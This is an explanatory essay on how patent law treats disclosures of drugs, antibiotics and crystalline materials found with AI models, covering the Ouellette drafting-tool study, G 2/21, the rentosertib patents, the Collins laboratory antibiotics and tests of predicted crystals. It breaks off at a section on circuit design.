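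Drafting software adds a further risk. Ouellette, Fang and Ouellette (2025), in *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?*, warn that AI will lead patent offices to grant more poorly disclosed patents, and to refuse good ones because of earlier AI-written documents that do not really disclose the invention. In an experiment described in Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they asked two patent-drafting tools, Edge and Vaero, and the general chatbot ChatGPT-4o for specifications of four fluid dynamics technologies. Two already existed, and the other two were hypothetical and nobody knew how to build them.

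For the existing technologies, the tools mostly gave enough detail for a skilled researcher to repeat the work, though they made some errors. For the hypothetical ones, none of the tools found a workable design, but they wrote credible-looking specifications. The researchers judged that many of the specifications would satisfy examiners at the current level of scrutiny.

The study covered only four technologies from one field, and today's models are much more capable than the ones it used. They would probably make fewer technical errors, which would make it harder for an examiner to spot an invention that nobody has built. Ouellette and colleagues recommend limiting patents to people who have done real inventive work. One way would be to require inventors either to carry out at least some version of the invention before filing or to meet stricter disclosure rules.

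### Europe and evidence that arrives later

European examiners treat an untested effect differently depending on what the applicant claims. If the firm claims only compound K, sufficiency of disclosure causes little trouble. Examiners consider K's effect on rust under inventive step, the European test for obviousness, because they credit an inventor only with problems the invention actually solves. If the firm includes the effect in the claim, as applicants do when they claim a known drug for treating a disease, whether the effect occurs becomes a question of sufficiency.

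Boards of appeal at the European Patent Office have long disagreed about evidence that applicants produce after filing. Some asked whether the application made the effect plausible, and others asked only whether it made the effect implausible. The Enlarged Board of Appeal, which settles such disagreements, took up the question in G 2/21 (2023), a case about a mixture of insecticides.

The Enlarged Board called plausibility a "generic catchword" and not a separate legal requirement. On inventive step, it decided that evidence may not be disregarded solely because it postdates the filing. The applicant may rely on an effect if a skilled person would derive it from the original application as "encompassed by the technical teaching and embodied by the same originally disclosed invention".

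The Enlarged Board described sufficiency as much stricter. The application as filed must contain proof of a claimed therapeutic effect, in particular if a skilled person would not find the effect credible without data, and later evidence cannot make up for missing proof. The European result is therefore close to the Japanese one for a claim to treating a disease with a drug that only a model has picked.

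The European Patent Office decision reviews older cases that resemble predictions by a model. In T 1329/04, the applicant guessed the functions of the protein GDF-9 by assigning it to a known family, although its sequence lacked a feature typical of that family. The board refused the patent, disregarding a later publication that confirmed GDF-9 was a growth factor. In T 488/16, the patent covered millions of compounds and contained only an assertion that they had been found active. The board also disregarded later work showing that one of them, dasatinib, was a potent inhibitor.

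Neither decision means that an applicant must always run experiments. In T 578/06, another board noted that the European Patent Convention does not require experimental proof as such. In T 887/14, a dispute over flea treatments, the patentee had not tested every member of a chemical family together with the insecticide spinosad. The board accepted the untested members partly because the patent gave a plausible mechanistic explanation of why they would behave like the tested ones, which an opaque predictor cannot supply.

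Boards have not applied G 2/21 uniformly. According to Potter Clarkson's *EPO Board of Appeal gives clarity on interpreting G2/21*, the board whose question led to G 2/21 did not insist on experimental proof in T 116/18. It came close to asking whether a skilled person would have found the effect implausible from the start. D Young & Co report that in T 1989/19 a board admitted late tests showing that a powder's water content made it more stable in storage. EIP's *EPO Board of Appeal applies the G2/21 test for post-published evidence* describes a case in which the patentees claimed that one form of a substance was better than another, and the board found that nobody could derive the improvement from the original application.

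Just Patent Law's *T 0655/24* (2026) reports a stricter decision about a mutation in an antibody. The board would consider later data only if the effect was "already credible from the disclosure in the application as filed". Under this reading, a firm that files on a bare prediction and tests K a year later could not rely on the results unless the application gave readers some reason to trust the prediction. Under the reading in T 116/18, the firm might succeed if nobody had a reason to doubt the prediction.

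The status of prophetic examples is uncertain in Europe too. Inf'OGM, a French campaign site on genetically modified organisms, describes a dispute in which the EPO agreed that a single hypothetical example of how to produce an antibody could be enough in principle, but the patentee could not show that it was enough in that case and lost the patent.

### What an examiner should ask for

If the firm claims compound K alone, an examiner needs only a measurement of K against untreated steel, at the dose and salinity in the claim. The examiner could also reasonably ask for a repeat on a fresh batch. K had the best result of 40 successes, and the best of 40 noisy results is usually partly due to luck, so the second measurement will probably be somewhat below 90 percent. K would still deserve its patent, but the firm should not promise the higher figure in its application.

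For a mixture like the glue in Case 51, the tests should cover the edges of the claimed ranges, because the ingredients interact and a good result in the middle does not show that the mixture works at the edges. The applicant could make batches with the least and the most of compound A, each combined with the least and the most of compound B. Adding a few from the middle would still keep the total under a dozen.

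If the applicant wants a prediction to stand in for a test, the examiner should ask how many of the model's picks were made and how many of those failed. The applicant should have fixed the model and the list before testing, and drawn the sample at random. The examiner should also ask what share of the original pool was likely to work, and whether the tested compounds are as unfamiliar as the claimed ones. Overall accuracy doesn't provide this information. Precision, the share of picks that work, matters even more when the applicant claims a whole class, because every wrong pick is then a claimed compound that doesn't work.

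Drug applicants cannot be expected to run trials in patients before filing, but they can usually test a drug in cells or animals. Freilich sampled 1,000 prophetic examples, which describe experiments the applicant has not run. Only 1.9 percent described human studies, while 91.4 percent described laboratory work outside living cells, so a laboratory could have run most of these experiments.

An American examiner cannot demand any of this without a reason to doubt the application. A low base rate of success often provides one. If fewer than one candidate in a hundred works and the applicant does not report the model's precision, a skilled person has no grounds to believe that an untested pick works. The examiner can say so in the rejection and ask for data.

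## Disclosing a molecule found by a model

Once a chemist has made and tested a compound that a model proposed, writing the patent application is mostly routine. The application needs the compound's structure, a way to make it and a test result, plus a dose if the claims cover a treatment. Applicants who use models have disclosure problems when they file on far more structures than they have tested, or file before they have found the compound they will later want to claim.

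### What the text contains

The structure is a drawing or systematic name that specifies every atom and bond. A molecular formula is not enough, because it only counts atoms and many different molecules can share one. The synthesis gives the starting materials and steps, usually with measurements of the product so readers can check that they have made the same molecule. The assay is the test, which for an antibiotic might measure the lowest concentration that stops a bacterium from growing.

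A claim to treating patients also needs a usable dose. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit held the drug company Wyeth's claims invalid for lack of enablement. According to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries July 15, 2026* (2026), the dose ranges for certain compounds were "projected", and Wyeth had not explained how it derived them. Witnesses, including Wyeth's own experts, testified that the ranges for at least two of its three example compounds exceeded what people can tolerate. Software can project a dose for any molecule, so applicants who use models could easily make the same mistake.

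A protein is in some ways easier to disclose than a small molecule. It is a chain of 20 common amino acids, so an applicant can write it as a string of letters, and software that designs proteins can output the string directly. A laboratory can order DNA that encodes the string and use cells to make the protein, although some designs fold badly and cells fail to make others.

The difficulty returns when the applicant also claims close variants. Suppose a model designs an antibody fragment 120 amino acids long, and a firm claims every sequence at least 90 percent identical to it. The claim allows up to 12 changes and covers more than 10³¹ sequences. Nobody could list them all, let alone test them, and courts have tended to invalidate claims to whole classes of antibodies.

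### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system, PandaOmics, to choose the protein to target and another, Chemistry42, to design the molecule. Steptoe's *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III. Its Patents Name Only People* reconstructs the search from the company's publications. PandaOmics ranked the enzyme TNIK first among the kinases (a family of signalling proteins) it considered for fibrosis. Chemistry42 ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose structures that would block TNIK.

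People made several of the choices along the way. They picked the pocket where the enzyme binds its fuel, ATP, as the site the molecule should fit. They added a chemical condition to narrow the model's output, then chose which of the proposed molecules to make and test. The programme took about 18 months from choosing the target to nominating a candidate.

The team had a mechanism in mind from the start because it had asked for a molecule that blocks TNIK. Only trials could show whether blocking TNIK helps patients. Insilico Medicine reports that patients who took 60 mg a day gained 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3. According to Drug Target Review, the company has since begun a Phase III trial, the large final test before approval. The reported results and the Phase III trial both came years after the first patent filing.

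Insilico filed a provisional application in February 2019 and full applications a year later. One became the patent *Kinase inhibitors* (2023), which claims compounds. *Methods of Inhibiting Kinases* (Aliper, Aladinskiy and Zavoronkovs, 2020) covers the use of such compounds to block the enzyme and lists those three as the only inventors. The compound patent's background, summary and claims do not mention AI, and they don't need to, for the same reason that the firm with compound K need not describe its predictor.

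Its main claim covers "Formula A", a skeleton of four rings with slots for other chemical groups. Dependent claims, which narrow the main one, list what may fill the slots. One list gives 18 options for a single slot, and another gives more than 80 options for the group attached to each of two rings. Filling these three slots gives more than 100,000 possible molecules, even if the rings and the position of each group on its ring stay the same.

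Three other claims together name more than 60 individual compounds. Rentosertib is not among them, going by the structure in the Chemical Probes Portal's *Rentosertib* entry. The closest compound is probably C-5, which differs in three places. It has an extra chlorine atom, lacks a methyl group at one end, and has a four-carbon group where rentosertib has a three-carbon one. To reach rentosertib from the lists, a reader would have to pick the right entry for each position.

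Steptoe reads the patent as covering rentosertib. A claim can cover a molecule, so that selling it infringes, even if the text doesn't describe that molecule as an invention in its own right. Insilico's lawyers seem to have anticipated this problem, because they included a standard sentence under which describing a group also describes "any individual member or subgroup". That sentence probably carries little weight, because it is easy to add and doesn't identify which member matters.

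The European Patent Office's *Analogs for the Treatment of Disease* (2024) records a second family of Insilico applications, dating from February 2021, which produced two American patents in December 2022. A chemical supplier's data sheet, MedChemExpress' *TNIK&MAP4K4-IN-2*, describes compound 112 from that family. It has the same molecular formula as rentosertib and halves TNIK's activity at a concentration between 12 and 120 nanomolar. A numbered compound with a measured result is much better evidence of possession than inclusion in a list, though the matching formula does not prove that compound 112 is rentosertib.

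A challenger can raise a model's role in court even if the patent does not mention the model. Steptoe points out that a challenger could use Insilico's publications to argue that the AI conceived rentosertib. If a court agreed, Insilico might be unable to correct the list of inventors, because the law bars it from naming the AI and there may be no human to add. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit held that a patent with an incorrect list of inventors is invalid if the list cannot be corrected.

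### Two antibiotics

James Collins's laboratory at MIT searched for antibiotics without choosing a target. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) started from predictors trained on laboratory tests of about 39,000 compounds. The tests recorded whether each compound stopped bacteria from growing, but not how.

The team used the predictors to score 45.9 million fragments, which are small pieces of molecules. Two generators then grew promising fragments into complete molecules. One made random chemical changes and kept the molecules that scored well. The other was a neural network trained on 1.7 million known compounds. In a separate run, the generators started without a fragment. Software then removed molecules that looked toxic to human cells or too similar to known antibiotics, and chemists and suppliers judged which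 of the rest they could make.

| Starting point | Target bacterium | Structures generated | Compounds made and tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment F1 | *N. gonorrhoeae* | 7.5 million | 2 | 1 |
| Fragment F2 | *S. aureus* | 3.4 million | 0 | – |
| F2, cut down to make synthesis easier | *S. aureus* | 18.3 million | 16 | 1, barely |
| No fragment | *S. aureus* | 29.0 million | 22 | 6 |

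Krishnan and colleagues report in their summary that 7 of 24 compounds worked. This count excludes the 16 compounds in the cut-down fragment batch, of which only one worked, at the highest concentration tested. Including them, 8 of 40 worked, or 20 percent, which is still a good result for molecules that nobody had made before.

The failures in synthesis matter as much for a patent. Chemists tried to make 27 of the molecules grown from F1 and succeeded with two. They gave up on all five they chose from F2 because none could be made in a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. A skilled person may therefore be unable to make a molecule that a generator proposes, even when its structure looks normal.

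The best compound against gonorrhoea, NG1, stopped the bacterium at 0.5 micrograms per millilitre. In infected mice, five doses within 24 hours cut the number of bacteria about a thousandfold. To find the mechanism, the researchers then added NG1 to the contents of broken-up bacteria, where it destabilised LptA, a protein that helps build the outer membrane. Bacteria exposed to NG1 also produced more messenger RNA for LptA, and several other experiments were consistent with NG1 acting on this protein. The researchers think LptA is the main target.

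DN1, the best compound against *S. aureus*, cleared a drug-resistant skin infection in mice. It also disturbs bacterial membranes, but its effects are broader and not limited to one protein, according to MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds*. The team can therefore name a likely target for NG1 but not for DN1, though a patent application would be much the same for either.

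### The long list

Krishnan and colleagues posted their generators' output online as *Datasets from "A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design"* (2024). If a firm put such a list into a patent application instead, the 36 million molecules generated from the fragment F1 or from no fragment would fill about 730,000 pages, at 50 structures a page. Two years later, the firm might test some of them, find that one kills gonorrhoea, and amend its application to claim that one.

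The structure was in the text, but a reader on the filing date had no reason to single out that line. The classic authority on this problem is *In re Ruschig*, a 1967 case about a compound that a chemist could easily have derived from the applicants' example. The court compared the application to a forest and looked for "blaze marks which single out particular trees", like the cuts walkers made in trees to mark a trail. It found nothing in the application that pointed to the claimed compound.

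In a patent application, the blaze mark that points to a particular compound is usually a worked example with a test result. A stated preference for the compound or a narrower claim that names it can also serve. The application must contain the blaze mark on its filing date.

The firm's list contains every molecule in full, whereas Ruschig's application never wrote out the compound in question. This difference would be a good argument for the firm if the list had ten entries, because a chemist can read ten structures and consider each. A list of 36 million is in effect a general formula with every member written out, and on the filing date the firm knew no more about the molecule that eventually succeeded than about any other entry. The list also gives no synthesis, and the Collins laboratory's experience suggests that a competent chemist would be unable to make many of the entries.

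The firm might also print each molecule's score and call the highest scores blaze marks. Courts do not seem to have decided whether a score can serve as one. If every entry has a score, every entry is marked, and the marks differ only in value. A ranked shortlist of 20 molecules, with a synthesis for each, would be more convincing, and a court might well accept that the applicant possessed those 20 structures. The firm would still have to show that they work, and a score is poor evidence of that. Both F1 compounds that the Collins laboratory managed to make had high scores, but only one killed bacteria.

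Courts apply the same reasoning to general descriptions. Weil's *Priority Document That Broadly Outlines Possible Structures Fails to Provide Adequate Written Description Support* reports a recent Federal Circuit decision about antibody-drug conjugates, molecules in which a chemical linker ties a toxic drug to an antibody. The patentee lost its early filing date because its first application outlined many possible linkers without describing the narrower group it later claimed.

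### The price of filing early

American applicants often begin with a provisional application, which is cheap and not examined. It can secure an early filing date, so that anything published afterwards does not count as prior art. Duane Morris' *2 Does Not Equal 1* (2026) warns that the later patent gets this date only if the provisional shows that the inventor already possessed what the patent claims.

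Enanta Pharmaceuticals lost a patent on antiviral compounds this way in June 2026. It had filed its provisional application in July 2020 and the application that became the patent in November 2021 (Bazrod, Puknys and Cagwin, *“2” Does Not Provide Written Description Support for “1”*, 2026). The dispute was about one position in the molecule, where the provisional allowed a group with a chain of 2 to 12 carbon atoms and the later patent allowed 1 to 12 (Schwabe, *Enanta Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Pfizer Inc*, 2026). Nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Pfizer's Covid-19 drug Paxlovid, has a single carbon in that position.

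Pfizer disclosed nirmatrelvir in April 2021, between Enanta's two filings, and Enanta sued in 2022. Pfizer's disclosure counted against the patent only if the patent lost its 2020 priority date, because Enanta would then be claiming a molecule that Pfizer had already made public.

The trial judge asked whether "2" was an obvious typing error for "1" and decided it was not. IP Update's *Compound errors* (2026) explains that the Federal Circuit upheld the result but thought the proper question was whether the provisional showed possession of the later-claimed compounds. Fed Circuit Blog's *Enanta Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Pfizer Inc* reports that Enanta had argued on appeal that its list was expressly non-limiting and that other parts of the provisional would have shown a skilled reader that it possessed the full range. The court rejected this argument, leaving all the patent's claims invalid.

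*Ruschig* also turned on one carbon atom, and in both cases the judges cared only whether the applicant had written the compound down.

A team may be tempted to file early, because a model can rank half a million molecules before anyone has made one, and a competitor with a similar model may be close behind. But the ranking changes as the team tests batches, retrains the predictor and searches again, so the compound it finally develops may differ by a few atoms from anything in the first filing. That compound gets the filing date of the first application that described it.

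Losing the early date does no harm if nothing relevant became public in the meantime. An applicant cannot know that in advance, so the safest course is to file again whenever a new compound tests well, which is roughly what Insilico did. Widening every range in the first filing is a weaker remedy. Writing "1 to 12" would have prevented Enanta's omission, but making every list as long as possible adds more compounds without directing the reader to any particular one.

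### Why one tested molecule is the easy case

If the Collins laboratory claimed only DN1, a reader could make it from the synthesis, confirm its identity with standard instruments and repeat the test on *S. aureus*. Chemistry counts as an unpredictable field, which usually hurts applicants, but this claim requires no prediction because it covers one compound, which the researchers tested. As with compound K, not knowing the mechanism does not weaken the disclosure.

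This ignorance begins to matter when the claim extends to molecules related to DN1. In the laboratory's work on NG1, for example, chemists made 74 variants, mostly by altering two parts of the molecule, and only eight worked. Those eight needed concentrations 32 to 64 times as high as NG1 did. Another variant, bought from a supplier, did better but was still eight times weaker than NG1. A chemist who had read only about NG1 could not have predicted which variants would work.

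Disclosing a single molecule is the easy case, but an applicant can still get it wrong by describing the molecule incompletely. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that can behave differently in the body, and models that treat a molecule as a flat network of atoms and bonds often ignore the difference. Claim 8 of Insilico's compound patent lists A-60 and A-61 under the same chemical name, and does the same with A-62 and A-63, so a reader cannot tell from the names how the members of each pair differ. Whoever makes the compound has to determine which form it is and should state this in the application before filing.

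## Disclosing a material found by a model

A chemist who has a molecule's structure can usually plan a synthesis by working backwards through known reactions, a few bonds at a time. Planning how to make a crystal is harder, because people mix and heat powders or melt metals together and get whatever arrangement the atoms settle into. A predicted formula and structure don't show which starting materials, temperature or cooling rate will produce the crystal, or whether any will.

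### What calculated stability leaves out

Researchers judge a predicted crystal by its energy. They calculate it with density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, and compare it with the best mixture of rival compounds that contains the same atoms in the same proportions:

margin = energy of the crystal − energy of the best rival mixture.

Both energies are per atom, usually at absolute zero. If the margin is negative, the crystal cannot lower its energy by breaking up into competing materials, and researchers call it stable, or "on the hull".

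The comparison includes only rivals that somebody has calculated. It also can't show whether the atoms will reach the lowest-energy arrangement before they get stuck in another one. It assumes that each element keeps to its own sites in the crystal, but in a furnace two elements often share sites at random, which chemists call disorder. If they mix in equal amounts, the randomness lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per shared site (*k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature), or about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) at 1,000 °C. That can outweigh the energy the crystal saves by keeping the elements apart.

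### Predictions and syntheses from 2023 to 2025

Google DeepMind published the largest early set of predictions in November 2023. Its system, GNoME, generated candidates by swapping elements in known crystals or by trying random arrangements of the atoms in a formula. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy. The team checked the promising ones with density functional theory, added the results to the training data, and repeated the cycle. The team reported 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with those in earlier databases. About 380,000 of them still looked stable when also compared with each other. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

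According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that the GNoME candidates were novel, credible and useful at once. An entry in such a set is also a weak basis for a patent application, because it includes no recipe for making the material and no measurements of it. In Japan, the rule on untested products would normally be enough to defeat such an application.

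The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern that depends on where its atoms sit. In 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably disordered versions of the predicted compounds that chemists already knew, and most of the rest were already in the literature.

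The A-Lab team has since corrected its count to 36 of 57, with four more inconclusive, and explained that "new" meant new to its prediction platform. Patent examiners could not use that definition, because they compare a claim with everything public before the filing date.

Human experts now check the A-Lab's identifications. They scored the reliability of each analysis in *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of 1,035 A-Lab samples, but still could not reliably identify a small fraction of the phases (distinct crystalline substances). In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), language models chose the experiments on air-sensitive lithium compounds. One of the first 75 samples had both the purity and the conductivity the researchers wanted, compared with four of the last 75.

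Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures by starting from a random arrangement of atoms and removing the randomness step by step. A user can ask for a particular property. In January 2025 its developers reported asking for a material with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the proposals, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals. But tantalum and chromium shared sites in the sample, and chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes a later reanalysis that places the sample in a known family of disordered oxides.

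*MatterGen* (2023), an earlier preprint, describes a similar problem. It reports 43 stable crystals among 1,024 generated ones. The developers' software had marked one crystal as novel even though it was in the training set.

If someone had tried to patent the tantalum compound, a claim to "TaCr₂O₆" would have covered the 1971 material. A claim to TaCr₂O₆ with the two metals on separate sites might have been new, but the applicant's synthesis did not produce that structure.

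### Thirty-four predictions in a furnace

In the best recent test, Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida took 34 three-element formulas that public databases (the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database and Alexandria) listed as stable or nearly so, melted the elements together with an electric arc, and X-rayed the results. The last column of the table covers the case of an applicant who had claimed the predicted structure without making it.

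| What formed | Formulas | Effect on a claim to the predicted structure |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted structure, in a compound nobody had reported | 3 | The guess was right (for GdPt₂Ge, only if the applicant had relied on Alexandria) |
| The predicted structure, mostly ordered, in a family with a known member | 1 | Probably right, but open to an obviousness attack |
| The predicted structure, in a compound already in the literature | 2 | Not new |
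| A different structure with the same formula | 2 | The applicant claimed the wrong crystal |
| A crystal in which elements share sites | 11 | The applicant claimed the wrong crystal |
| A mixture of other phases | 11 | No product |
| Something unidentified | 4 | No product the applicant could point to |

The three new compounds were GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. The researchers chose arc melting because it is cheap and quick, so some of the failed attempts might succeed with another method. They also used a separate model to estimate, from a compound's formula alone, how likely it is to be disordered. The estimates were 0.20 or less for the three new compounds and more than 0.5 for nine of the ten disordered versions of a predicted structure. An applicant could use a similar model to decide which compounds to make.

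How often predicted compounds form depends heavily on the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier search in which Gautier and colleagues tried 16 compounds from one well-understood family, and 15 formed as predicted. Another group tried 15 sulfides and selenides and made none of them. A success rate in one family is therefore weak evidence that a prediction in another will hold.

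### The recipe and the evidence for it

A patent application for ZrPt₅Si must include the recipe for making it, which the databases lack. The Florida researchers found the compound in the button of metal immediately after melting. After they held the button at 1,000 °C for a week, the sample was 97 percent ZrPt₅Si by weight and the rest was ZrPt₃. An applicant who claims a nearly pure material must describe the week of heating. For a compound that reacts with air, the application must also specify the atmosphere used.

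The usual evidence of purity is Rietveld refinement. Software calculates the X-ray pattern that a mixture of crystals would give, then adjusts the proportions and atomic positions until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) gives a typical result for Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, a ceramic that conducts lithium. The sample was 91.4 percent target, 5.5 percent one by-product and 3.1 percent another, with an uncertainty of one or two percentage points.

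A good fit can mislead because ordered and disordered versions of a crystal give similar diffraction patterns. The applicant should therefore report the rejected fits as well as the chosen one. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) does part of this for Y₂MnFeO₆ by showing the fit with and without the target phase. For Hf₂MoIr, the Florida researchers looked for a peak at 23.6 degrees that only the ordered structure would produce. The peak was missing, so the molybdenum and iridium atoms had not ordered as predicted.

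Impurities matter for use as well. If a sample of ZrPt₅Si superconducted, the 3 percent of ZrPt₃ in it might be the cause, and a patent on ZrPt₅Si as a superconductor would then claim the wrong compound. The applicant could check by testing ZrPt₃ alone.

### Claiming by property, by pattern or by process

When a model takes a property as its input, the applicant may be tempted to claim the property itself, such as "a crystal with a bulk modulus above 200 gigapascals". That claim covers every such crystal, including ones nobody has found. A property is safer as one of several limits in a claim. Knobbe Martens' *2025 Federal Circuit Year in Review* (2026) includes *US Synthetic v. ITC*, where the patentee had described a diamond material partly by its magnetic measurements. The court held that the claims were to a composition of matter, not an abstract idea.

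A structural label can also cause problems. David Lambeth's patent on magnetic thin films required a "uniaxial symmetry broken structure". In September 2025 the Federal Circuit decided that the trial judge had misread the phrase and ordered a new trial on both infringement and enablement. The meaning of the phrase determines both which products infringe and how much the patent has to teach.

Claiming a calculated structure is risky, because even measured structures can be wrong. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) corrected the published structure of LuNiSn₄ using newly grown crystals. The original report had noted tin atoms impossibly close together, but the Materials Project still listed several related compounds with the mistaken arrangement. Two generative models, MatterGen and DiffCSP++, failed to find the correct one in the paper's tests. If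 the earlier chemists had patented LuNiSn₄ by their published structure, a rival selling the real crystal could have argued that it did not infringe.

An applicant who doesn't know the material's structure can define it by the process for making it, such as "the crystal obtained by melting these elements in these proportions and heating for a week at 1,000 °C". This is a product-by-process claim. American examiners allow it, but they compare the product, not the process, with the prior art, so the claim fails if somebody has already made the same crystal another way.

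Courts read product-by-process claims more narrowly. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Sandoz* (2009), a case about the crystalline antibiotic cefdinir, the full Federal Circuit held that only a product made by the claimed process infringes. The court specifically considered inventors who cannot work out a product's structure. They may claim the product by its process, but a rival who makes the same product by a different process does not infringe. European and Japanese examiners are stricter about allowing these claims and generally expect the applicant to show that no other definition was practicable.

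The cefdinir patent also contained a claim that identified the crystal by the peaks in its X-ray pattern. An applicant can measure the peaks without solving the structure, and the claim covers the crystal no matter how a rival makes it. Most applicants with a clean sample should probably prefer this kind of claim.

### Ranges with members nobody can make

Inventors of materials rarely want to claim a single formula, because a rival could replace a little of one element and avoid infringement. They claim ranges instead, and software can easily fill a range with predicted members. The Federal Circuit made this riskier in October 2026.

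*Satius v. Samsung* concerned a device for "transmitting electric or electromagnetic signals over air". The parties agreed that nobody can send a signal through air in electric form. IP/DE (2024), a blog on Delaware patent litigation, reported that a Delaware judge invalidated the claim for indefiniteness in December 2024 because one of its two alternatives was impossible. A claim is indefinite if readers cannot tell what it covers. IP Update explains that the Federal Circuit rejected this ground because the claim was clear, but still held it invalid because no specification could enable the full scope of a claim that covers something impossible. The ruling also invalidated the electromagnetic alternative, which works.

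The Florida results are a comparable case for materials. Suppose a firm had claimed TiPt₅X, where X is silicon or germanium, two elements that chemists often exchange. OQMD gives the silicon compound a margin of −16.5 meV per atom and the germanium compound −18.8. Alexandria gives −25.6 and −34.0. Both databases therefore favour the germanium compound, but the researchers managed to make only the silicon one. The germanium melt gave platinum and a platinum-germanium phase, and they could not identify any phase containing titanium.

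If TiPt₅Ge cannot exist, the claim includes an impossible alternative and might fail for silicon too. The firm could answer, as Satius could not, that a failed melt doesn't prove impossibility and a different method might work. But a challenger need only show that making the germanium compound would take undue experimentation.

The Federal Circuit took a more permissive view in an older case about explosives, *Atlas Powder v. du Pont* (1984). It held that a claim may include some combinations that don't work, unless there are so many that readers must experiment unduly. That decision still binds later panels of the court. It is consistent with *Satius* if *Satius* applies only to alternatives that a claim names outright and that everyone agrees are impossible, though a judge could read *Satius* more broadly.

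Continuous ranges are harder to classify because a claim can cover compositions that don't form without naming them as alternatives. In TiPt₅Si₁₋ₓGeₓ, for example, *x* is the share of silicon that germanium replaces, and the compound may stop forming at some value between 0 and 1. A claim to the whole range would include everything past that value. The firm can make batches at several values of *x* and end its claim where the compound stops forming. It can also write separate claims to narrower ranges, since a court judges each claim on its own. Hooper (2026) advises patent owners to audit their claims for the impossible after *Satius*.

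### Published predictions as prior art

Public databases now contain millions of hypothetical structures, and examiners can search them. A claim is not new if an earlier public document describes something the claim covers and enables it, meaning that by the time the later applicant files, a skilled person could make it without undue experimentation.

Suppose a chemical company, rather than the Florida researchers, is the first to make ZrPt₅Si. The company finds that the compound speeds up a useful reaction and files a claim to "ZrPt₅Si" before anyone has published a synthesis. All three databases already list the compound as stable, with a margin of about −42 meV per atom in two and −22 in the third.

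The entries describe the compound, and the hundred thousand other entries in the list don't help the company. In *Ex parte A* (1990), the patent office's appeal board remarked that the Merck Index, a reference book, describes each of the ten thousand compounds it lists. A long list may therefore block other people's claims to a compound on it, even though the list's author could not have singled out that compound in a later claim.

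The company will argue that the entries do not enable the compound, because they include no recipe and only three of the 34 predictions in Florida gave new compounds with a predicted structure. But American examiners may presume that a publication enables what it describes, so the company needs evidence. Its own laboratory notebook will not help if the first attempt used the ordinary method of melting the elements and then heating the button. The failures with other formulas show that it is hard to know which entries will form, but the claim covers only one entry, and a reader who tried that one by a routine method would get it. The firm with compound K could omit its predictor because finding a compound is different from making it, and here the same distinction hurts the applicant. A court would probably find that ZrPt₅Si is not new, although courts do not seem to have decided the point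 for machine-made lists.

The answer changes if the compound can be made only by an unusual method. According to Zhang and colleagues, one crystal form of NiSn₂ appears only after treatment at 10 gigapascals, about 100,000 times atmospheric pressure. If a database had listed that form before anyone thought of using high pressure, the entry would probably not have enabled it. In *In re Wiggins* (1973), the court held that merely naming compounds in an article did not defeat a later claim, given evidence that attempts to make them had failed. Applicants should therefore keep dated records of failed attempts to make the compound by ordinary methods.

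The wording of a claim also affects which database entries could be used to challenge it. OQMD and Alexandria list different structures of GdPt₂Ge as the most stable, and the one that formed was Alexandria's. A claim to "GdPt₂Ge" could be challenged with both entries, while a claim to the structure that formed could be challenged mainly with Alexandria's.

If the company loses its claim to the compound, it can still claim the catalytic use, or a process that includes an inventive step. Those claims must also be non-obvious, and even an entry that isn't enabling can count as a suggestion. An examiner would ask whether a skilled person had a reasonable expectation of success. A success rate of 3 in 34 would help the applicant, while 15 in 16 would hurt. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) reports that, for highly symmetrical crystals,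 generative models add little to what researchers could reach by swapping elements in known structures. An examiner could argue that a skilled person might have tried those swaps anyway.

One enabling entry can also defeat a broad claim. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit clarifies requirements for whether a prior art reference is enabling* describes *Agilent v. Synthego* (2025), in which the court repeated that prior art needs to enable only one embodiment of the challenged claim. A patentee, by contrast, must enable the claim's full scope. In *Titanium Metals v. Banner* (1985), one data point on a graph in a Russian article defeated claims to a range of titanium alloys, even though the article did not mention the corrosion resistance that the inventors had discovered. If the company claimed every mixture from ZrPt₅Si to TiPt₅Si, an enabling entry for either end would defeat the claim.

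An applicant cannot establish that a material is new by searching databases alone. The Florida researchers screened out known compounds mainly by the databases' own labels, and learned only from a later literature search that chemists had already reported YSnCu, ScCrC₂ and YCoSi. The Materials Project labels YSnCu "theoretical", although the main database of measured crystals includes it. They also found that a 1974 paper had listed the formula YCoSi₃ without a structure. If the chemists in 1974 made the same crystal, a claim to YCoSi₃ today would probably fail, even though nobody published its structure until 2026.

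## Disclosing a circuit found by a model

A foundry (a factory that makes chips) deposits metal in very nearly the pattern an engineer draws, whereas a furnace may not produce the crystal that a database predicts. An inventor can therefore describe many circuits completely by giving the drawing and the materials, even if nobody knows why the pattern works. Radio chips are the clearest examples because software now draws parts of them.

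### Chips that look like QR codes

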